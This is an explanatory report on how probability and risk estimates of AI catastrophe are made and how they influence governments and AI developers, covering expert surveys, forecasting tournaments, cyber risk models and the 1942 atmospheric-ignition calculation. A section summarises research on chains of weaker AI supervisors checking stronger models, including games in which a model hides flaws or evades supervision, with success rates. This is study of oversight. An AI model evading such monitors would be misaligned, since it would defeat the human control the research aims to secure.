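# How quantitative estimates of catastrophe influence government and developer behaviour on AI risk

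## What a catastrophe estimate is and how it can change behaviour

A catastrophe estimate is a number for the probability of a very large harm, its size, or both. Physicists, atmospheric chemists and reactor engineers made such estimates for nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and power stations long before anyone made them for artificial intelligence. In AI, the harms include engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Academic researchers, professional forecasters and AI developers all publish estimates, often in the hope that somebody will act on them. It is hard to establish whether anybody has, because governments and companies usually have several reasons for what they do. An estimate may be only one of those reasons, or an argument they adopted after deciding.

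### Kinds of estimate

A consequence model calculates the harm that would follow if a given event happened, but not how likely the event is. The best-known example is the calculation of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet after a nuclear war. For AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats the size of the harm from, say, an AI-assisted biological weapon as a separate problem from how such an attack would begin.

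An elicited probability is based on people's judgement, given in a survey, forecasting tournament or public statement. Researchers use such probabilities when there are no past events to count. To be usable, an estimate needs to specify a period and a condition. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 participants, gave a mean probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. Many other figures are less specific. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. Some people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over the future,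 so two people who both answer 10% may have different events in mind.

The main objection to using such numbers in policy comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that imposes burdens on people because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to them, and that the explanation must come from the forecaster. Astronomers can explain their estimates for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to infer from these how often large ones occur. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a theory to calculate from. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that people who state their beliefs as probabilities can be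 held to account, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. This is true of questions that resolve within a few years, but it does not help with extinction, on which nobody can build up a track record.

A risk model is a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, with a frequency, probability or size attached to each link. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace the idea to the engineers' definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply it to cyberattacks with four factors:

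annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, twenty criminal groups each make five attempts a year, for a total of 100. Each attempt has to get through three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. That makes one success a year on average, and at $50 million of damage per success, the average annual harm is $50 million. If an AI system raises the probability of the last step from 0.1 to 0.3, the average annual harm rises to $150 million. The $100 million increase is the marginal risk, the harm that an AI system adds to what would have happened without it.

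In real models, each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and repeated attempts are seldom independent. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so a model that treats every attempt alike will understate the chance of an eventual breach. Murray and colleagues also ask experts for a range for each factor instead of a single value. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a result such as "a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". Much of the input is still expert judgement, but it is split into separate estimates, so a critic who thinks the second step is harder than the model assumes can dispute that step alone.

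### Expected harm and the time horizon

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all the outcomes. If an accident has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing a million, its expected harm is 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 deaths, nearly all from the less likely outcome. If a second analyst puts the chance of a million deaths at 0.01%, the total falls to 200. Disputes over very small probabilities matter so much for catastrophes because the part of the calculation with the least evidence behind it can make up almost all of the total.

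The period matters as much as the probability. Take a danger with a 1% chance of occurring each year, the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.904. So the risk over the decade is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A constant 1% annual risk of catastrophe amounts to about 63% over a century, but only about 3.9% over the four years a minister might expect to spend in office. This may be one reason politicians and forecasters react differently to the same danger.

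Published estimates cover very different periods. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the book *The Precipice* for a probability of about 1 in 1,000 per century of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1 in 100,000 per year. Comparing the century figure with a five-year figure for AI requires converting one of them. Some dangers have no yearly rate because the risk comes from a single event, such as the first test of a new weapon or the first run of a new machine. Delaying such an event by a year does not by itself make it more dangerous.

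### Whose decisions are at stake

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. All five have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, as has the chip maker Nvidia. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA) reports that they agreed in December 2026 to dates for hiring outside auditors and setting internal controls. The United States government matters most because these companies are American, but it has so far preferred voluntary measures, and binding rules have come from the states. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) lists a California law in force since January 2026, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and compulsory yearly audits in Illinois from 2028. Congress could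 go further, although overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). China matters because its companies are the chief foreign rivals of the American ones, and the European Union matters because it has a large market and its own AI law. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in September 2026 in calling for mandatory testing.

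### Five routes from number to action

An estimate can change behaviour most directly when the people in charge of a project use it to decide whether to stop or continue the work. They know the work best, but they also have the most to lose from stopping. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that his colleagues persuaded him to halt the experiment because they feared the bacteria would escape. Two years later a committee under Berg asked for a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Biologists disagreed about whether the moratorium was needed, but they kept to it without any legislation. In this account, Berg acted on a fear of escape rather than a calculated probability, so a concern could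 change behaviour in this way without a number attached.

Officials and managers can also enter an estimate into a cost-benefit analysis. In the invented example above, a safeguard that undoes the AI system's effect on the last step prevents $100 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that per year. The same method can be used to evaluate a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the reduction in AI risk from delaying superintelligence by a year, about 1% on its assumptions, with a 0.0001% increase in the risk from natural disasters, and concludes that delay would be worthwhile if those were the only two dangers. With a harm as large as extinction, though, the answer depends almost wholly on the probability. A one-in-a-million chance that eight billion people die comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance comes to 80 million, so an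 analyst needs to know which probability is closer to the truth to work out how much a safeguard is worth.

A legislature or regulator can turn an estimate into a legal limit. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. Manufacturers have to show that their designs meet this limit. Other rules use a severity threshold, an amount of harm in deaths or money that determines whether the rule applies. These rules don't require anyone to calculate a probability. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability in an AI system at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Murray and colleagues object that ability is only a source of risk, and that capability thresholds leave out who would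 misuse the system and how the harm would happen. Touzet and colleagues propose a system closer to aviation's, in which developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit fixed in advance.

Estimates can put an issue on the political agenda without settling what anyone should do about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites two policy efforts that grew out of concern about existential risk from AI. The British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened an international summit in 2023, and the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The paper also argues that this concern goes further than the arguments for it support. Drawing attention to a risk with an estimate is therefore an unreliable way to get good policy, because the estimate can attract attention whether or not it is sound,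 and people may attend the same summit even if they disagree about the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

Finally, an estimate can give rivals a shared reason to hold back together. A developer that delays a model on its own loses time and customers to its competitors, and much of the danger remains if they carry on. It has more reason to accept a limit that binds everyone, if it believes in the danger and expects the others to comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites probability estimates from AI scientists and company heads to support a halt covering all the relevant companies and governments. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) offers a precedent, claiming that Reagan and Gorbachev both credited nuclear-winter research with a major part in their arms cuts.

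Voluntary restraint, meaning a delay, limit or halt that the law does not require of a developer, occurs even without such an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only a law could make the whole industry comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

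### How to tell whether an estimate had influence

AI has no history of catastrophes to study, so much of the evidence on these routes has to come from older risks. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and Ackerman, 2022) draws on biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, each of which resembles AI in some respect. Biotechnology offers large benefits along with its dangers, states raced one another to build nuclear weapons, and fossil fuel companies played down global warming to protect their profits. The asteroid case is encouraging because officials learned to take seriously a risk that people had once laughed at. The paper's first general lesson is that the extreme severity of a risk may not lead people to reduce it, so a large estimate may not be enough to prompt action. Incentives and outlook affect how people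 see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. Success often depends on winning over those who stand to lose from the remedy, and wider social and political conditions affect both the risk and the response.

Research on how officials use science gives similar grounds for caution. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes several ways officials use research. They may apply a finding directly to a decision, cite it to support a proposal, or use it because a law requires them to. A finding may also slowly change how they think about a problem. Some organisations collect research with no intention of taking it seriously. Direct application is uncommon. By one estimate in the report, evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2% of American non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. Officials who cite research are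 more often justifying an opinion they already held than explaining a change of mind.

A citation alone is therefore weak evidence that an estimate influenced a decision. Assessing that claim also requires asking whether a decision changed, whether the people who made it cited the estimate, whether the timing fits, and whether other causes would have been enough on their own.

Evidence that an estimate influenced a decision varies in strength. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence in a single case by the kind of test it provides. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Timing is one such test. If a minister supports a bill by quoting an extinction estimate that appeared a year after civil servants finished drafting it, the estimate did not produce the bill. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a hypothesis, though its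 absence does not rule the hypothesis out. An example would be the minutes of a private meeting at which officials heard a number and reversed their plan. A speech that mentions the number is usually only a "straw in the wind", which makes influence slightly more believable.

The hardest question is whether something other than the estimate caused the change in behaviour. In late November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described fears of an AI catastrophe as higher than ever and said California was proposing emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. It traced the alarm to a report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own development work, which is a measurement of what AI can do rather than an estimate of catastrophe. Anyone who credited the proposals to published extinction probabilities would first have to account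 for the effect of that report. Collier adds in a later note to his article that rival explanations can be true together. An estimate may bring forward a decision that public pressure would eventually have forced, or it may matter only in combination with that pressure.

When an estimate clears a project, no decision visibly changes, because the work goes on as planned. The estimate still mattered if the people in charge would have stopped had the number been higher. A limit they set before doing the calculation can be evidence of this.

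## How estimates of AI catastrophe are made and how far they can be trusted

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people for their estimates, and only a few come from risk models. Surveys can reach thousands of researchers but collect little information about the reasons for their answers. In a risk model the reasoning is explicit, but the estimate covers only the dangers that the modellers thought to include.

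### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, whether or not they work on safety. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

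The most often quoted estimates come from a survey question about how likely future AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it in October 2023, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

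AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the concern that a single awkward wording produced these results. It says the 2023 survey had four versions of the question about outcomes close to extinction, and everyone who completed the survey got two of them. One version asked about "extremely bad outcomes", with extinction as an example. The median answer was 10% on one version and 5% on the others.

The low response rate is a more serious problem. A reader of AI Impacts' summary objected that only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about it. The survey team found similar response rates across most of the groups it could compare, but this doesn't show whether the people who replied had different attitudes from those who didn't.

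AI Impacts ran the fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. On the general question the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, on the figures in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

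The median had therefore doubled in fourteen months, while the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. Portfolio also gives results pooled over three versions of the question, in which 51% of 1,489 respondents chose 10% or more. If about twenty of that 51% had said 5% instead, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next even when opinion has changed only a little.

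Wording affects the survey's forecasts of when AI will reach human level much more than its estimates of extinction risk. Respondents to the latest edition gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year difference is hard to explain as a considered view. The difference was 69 years in the 2023 edition, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats that difference as a sign of how much such answers depend on framing. The answers to the extinction questions may be more consistent simply because respondents have the same few round numbers in mind each time.

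Estimates also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, but people who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already. AI Impacts' sample probably has too few researchers from frontier developers, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert study with 272 participants, has a similar gap, since nine of its experts worked at a frontier AI company and 102 at universities. Insiders know about systems that nobody outside has seen, but their careers and shares depend on those systems, so adding more of them would not necessarily make the average more accurate.

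Survey results often lose part of their meaning by the time they reach the public. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, told the broadcaster TVW that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, so respondents would have counted outcomes in which humanity survives under the control of machines. Language models can also appear to confirm published results by repeating them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers, and warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo published expert polls in the training data.

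### Tournaments and conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022 to address some of these problems. The 169 participants included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars). They exchanged arguments over several months and could earn money for persuading others.

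Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts put it at 0.25% or below, and a quarter at 12% or above. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters were at 1% or below. Months of argument hardly brought the groups closer, and according to the Institute's report, few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

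The superforecasters' and specialists' median estimates still differed about eightfold after the participants had seen each other's evidence, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better discussion will produce a number everyone can accept. Past research gives some reason to favour the superforecasters, because people trained in forecasting have tended to predict better than specialists. However, that research covers events like elections, where forecasters quickly learn whether they were right.

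The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, this has worked as well as scoring against real outcomes. It relies on careful thought bringing people closer to the truth and therefore closer to each other. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction. They also expect the published medians to anchor forecasts in any later tournament, so estimates may converge even if forecasters have learned nothing new.

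Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts repeatedly, asked members what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute at first published as though it were the probability of rapid progress. It restored the original wording after readers complained, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

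| Exercise | Who answered | Event and period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | 10% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |

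None of these questions specifies what governments will do in the meantime. A reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. A low forecast from such a person is not an argument against restrictions, because it assumes they will happen. Personal estimates have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from current and former AI company researchers, among them more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no date, and 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates cover different periods and conditions, their average would not be the probability of any particular event.

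*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) gives separate risk estimates for specified AI capabilities and safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to assume that AI systems could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% when they were asked to assume both that ability and a set of safeguards, including compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and tighter protection of the AI models.

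These answers are more useful to an official than a single probability of doom. An annual risk of 1.5% comes to about 14% over ten years, and 0.3% to about 3%, so the forecasts imply a large benefit from safeguards. They also include a condition that can be checked, a test score. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists' score only after 2030, but researchers found that a model released in April 2025 already did. Such a large error about timing is a reason for some doubt about the experts' other answers. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is still a judgement, since nobody has seen an AI-enabled epidemic. A model may also do well on a written test without helping anyone much in a laboratory.

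### Modelled estimates

Murray and colleagues try to make such judgements easier to inspect. They use a six-step method to quantify the four factors in the annual harm formula given earlier.

An analyst begins by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method of attack, because nobody can model every possible attack. The analyst then builds a risk model for each scenario from the four factors and estimates the baseline, which is the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Next, the analyst chooses indicators, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, that might show how much a given AI system would help attackers. Experts estimate how each factor would change at a given score. Finally, a computer combines the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for total harm.

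Suppose, in another invented example, that criminals without AI make 100 attacks a year on hospitals, that 2% succeed and that each success does $50 million of damage. The expected harm is

100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year

An AI system then reaches a test score at which the experts expect 150 attacks a year, of which 4% succeed:

150 × 0.04 × $50 million = $300 million a year

The number of attacks has risen by half and the success rate has doubled, so expected harm has tripled from $100 million to $300 million a year, a marginal risk of $200 million a year. More attacks alone would have added $50 million, and a higher success rate alone would have added $100 million. An analyst who studied each effect separately would miss the remaining $50 million, which arises because the additional attacks also succeed more often.

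The chance of a very bad year rises by much more. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability of seven or more successes in a year, and so more than $300 million of damage, rises from about 0.4% to about 39%. This is why Murray and colleagues want results stated as the probability that damage exceeds some amount. Two AI systems with the same expected harm can differ greatly in how often they would lead to a disaster.

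The inputs are still uncertain. If the experts in the example considered 120 to 200 attacks plausible, with a success rate of 2% to 8%, expected harm could be anywhere from $120 million to $800 million. Murray and colleagues collect the estimates with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts first answer alone, then see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, so the team is also exploring using language models as estimators once it has compared their answers with those of human experts. Since 241 models repeated the survey figure, one check could be whether a model has worked out its estimate or is repeating a published one.

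The estimates are hard to test because there are few records of harm traceable to AI. For biological weapons, the rarity of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the baseline. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues say that a model predicting a tenfold rise in damage can be corrected if yearly losses do not change. A forecast of "significantly" higher damage could not be corrected in that way. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as job losses.

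Dependence between steps can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an AI system has a 10% chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, it completes both 1% of the time. But the skills may overlap, so that a system able to do the first can usually do the second. If it then manages the second step 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 6% of the time, six times as often. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for this reason. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. When an analyst enters a new test result for one variable, the probabilities of related variables change to match. The paper uses phishing as its case study, partly because researchers can measure several of the variables. However,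 experts have to supply many more numbers for a Bayesian network, because they must estimate each variable's probability for every combination of the conditions it depends on.

### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate a risk much closer to extinction, the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. They call this probability the "Compton constant" and recommend that AI companies compute it. The name refers to a 1945 calculation of whether the first nuclear test could set fire to the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, the physicist whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the paper, puts the constant at about 90% or higher for a race to build superhuman AI.

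The calculation concerns one proposed safeguard, in which a weaker but trusted AI system supervises a stronger one. Engels and colleagues treat supervision as a game and rate the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. They had language models of different strengths play four games: a debate, a war game, the party game Mafia (in which players try to identify the liars among them), and a game in which one model hides a flaw in a computer program and another looks for it. They used the results to estimate how fast models improve at supervising and at evading supervision as they become more capable overall.

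They then asked how well a chain of supervisors would do. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, and if that system passes, it checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, any of which can fail. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the chain succeeded in 51.7% of cases for the debate game, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaw and 9.4% for the war game.

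A failure rate of about 90% therefore matches two of the games closely and Mafia roughly, while the debate game would give a rate of 48%. Reading any of these figures as a probability of losing control requires assuming that the gap between the supervisor and the strongest system will be about 400 points when it matters, that the games resemble real supervision, that the stronger system is trying to escape, and that no other safeguard would catch it. The calculation does not estimate how likely any of these assumptions is. It does support the narrower conclusion that this method of supervision would be unreliable on its own across a wide gap in ability.

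### What the models leave out

Engineers developed quantitative risk models for machines whose parts they could list. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why these models work poorly for AI. An analyst studying a reactor can name the valves and pumps that might fail and work out the consequences. But a general-purpose AI system does an open-ended range of tasks for people its developer has never met, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Methods from computer security fit a little better, but their designers assumed human attackers whose abilities change slowly.

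*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also finds that researchers have written increasingly detailed scenarios for how AI might cause a disaster, but have few ways of assigning them probabilities. Laws and codes have been introduced anyway. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and there is no consensus on what would qualify. Two companies could therefore both comply and still produce estimates that can't be compared.

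*Dark Speculation* identifies a problem that better data would not solve. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who works only from past events gives every disaster in the other two groups a probability of zero, without ever having decided to. The paper names this habit after the Roman poet Lucretius. The mathematics it borrows from insurance shows the consequence. An insurer adds up losses as

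total loss = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + … + loss from event N

where N is the number of events in the period and each loss comes from a range of possible sizes. Both the expected number of events and the range of sizes have to come from somewhere. An event missing from the analyst's list adds nothing to either, however large it would be.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause, and that they repeat this many times. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the wind direction and the amount of explosive. No such attack has occurred, but insurers know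 which buildings they cover nearby, so they can estimate what one would cost them.

The scenario in that exercise is detailed because an underwriter can't put a price on something as vague as "a terrorist attack with radioactive material". Adding detail also restrains alarm, because each step has to be plausible and a frightening scenario may turn out to need several unlikely events in a row. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters matters because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may overestimate its probability. For a bomb in Atlanta, though, insurers have maps, property values and physics to work with. They have much less to work with for an AI system that escapes human control, so for the largest harms the underwriters would be guessing in the same way as survey participants. The method would add dangers to the list without necessarily making the probabilities more accurate.

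### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should disregard extinction forecasts altogether, because there is no record of similar events and no theory to calculate from. People have proposed substitutes for the record, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the questions that matter. Attempts at a theory have usually compared the computing power of AI systems with that of the brain. Even if that comparison were right, it would only help predict when superintelligent AI might arrive.

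Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's past success is little reason to trust an estimate of a rare disaster that she can't explain. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold exaggeration. Most events have true probabilities well above 1%, and on those the two forecasters agree exactly. Their overall scores would differ so little that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which of them was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

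These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, much of the random variation cancels out and fewer questions are needed. A rough calculation for the first scoring rule then gives around 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. A forecasting organisation could collect a thousand such questions over some years and learn who is good at judging rare events in general, such as bank failures or dam collapses. The other half of the objection would remain, because that skill may not carry over to judging the risk from superintelligent machines.

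Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high more often than too low. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules encourage the same bias. Under the one Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, whereas an excessive estimate for a rare event barely lowers the score. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also err downwards, but they set those reasons aside because people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the estimates they rely on.

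The most common reply is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability, because doing nothing assumes one as well. The arithmetic supports this. Take an invented measure that would cost $500 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe worth $100 trillion. It is worth buying if

0.5 × probability × $100 trillion > $500 billion

which means a probability above 1%. A government that turns the measure down is acting as though the probability were lower, whatever it says about uncertainty. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point. If forecasts are as unreliable as they claim, they cannot be confident either when they say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger.

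That criticism is fair, since their claim about restrictions is also a judgement about an unprecedented future, made without past cases or a theory to base it on. But the general reply shows only that every choice implies a limit on the probability. It doesn't help anyone find out whether the true probability is above or below that limit. The government in the example would reject the measure if it relied on the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, but would go ahead if it relied on the median AI expert's 3%. The reply would also apply to any danger that someone can describe, including an alien invasion. If the harm is large enough, as it is for those who count all the people who might ever live, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes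 belief in God worthwhile.

The dispute matters less for cheap measures. If the measure in the example cost $1 billion, it would be worth buying at any probability above 0.002%, and both medians are far above that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the other side but similarly recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In effect, they would accept the cheap measure but not the expensive one. A halt to AI development would be very expensive, so the unreliability of the numbers is a serious difficulty for its advocates.

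Officials need to know how much a particular measure would reduce the probability of extinction, and they could not learn this from even a reliable estimate of that probability. Another reader of the essay compared AI with asteroids, where it is easy to say what would happen if nobody did anything. AI exists only because people build it, and companies routinely try to make their products controllable, so there is no clear baseline without precautions for judging the effect of a new measure. The study of AI-enabled epidemics handles this better than the extinction surveys because its respondents estimated the risk with and without named safeguards.

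Public understanding of the numbers is another obstacle. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They say that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers then interpret those numbers as vague fears again.

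They object only to using the forecasts in public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A company can delay its own product because of a guess without justifying the delay to its competitors, but a government could not impose a delay on others on that basis. They also welcome forecasts of nearer events, such as how well AI will perform on a test or how many jobs it will change, because the results arrive soon enough to show who forecasts well. This partly applies to the modelled cyberattacks, since insurers and police forces count such losses every year.

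## When the people running the project make the estimate

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb, and those who later built large particle colliders, had to judge whether their own work could destroy the planet. Few people outside their field could check the answer, and the physicists wanted the work to go ahead. Each time they concluded it was safe to continue. Biologists have twice held back from some of their own research without calculating a probability.

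### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley, California, to discuss the design of an atomic bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

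*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, recalled what followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, and Teller later had a colleague, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in more detail.

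Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. It compares two rates. Fusion can spread through air only if

energy released by fusion each second > energy lost as radiation each second

Nuclei release energy when they fuse, but hot nuclei also pass heat to the surrounding electrons, which radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei reacted every time they touched.

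Even then, the energy losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any under consideration. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, through Compton scattering.

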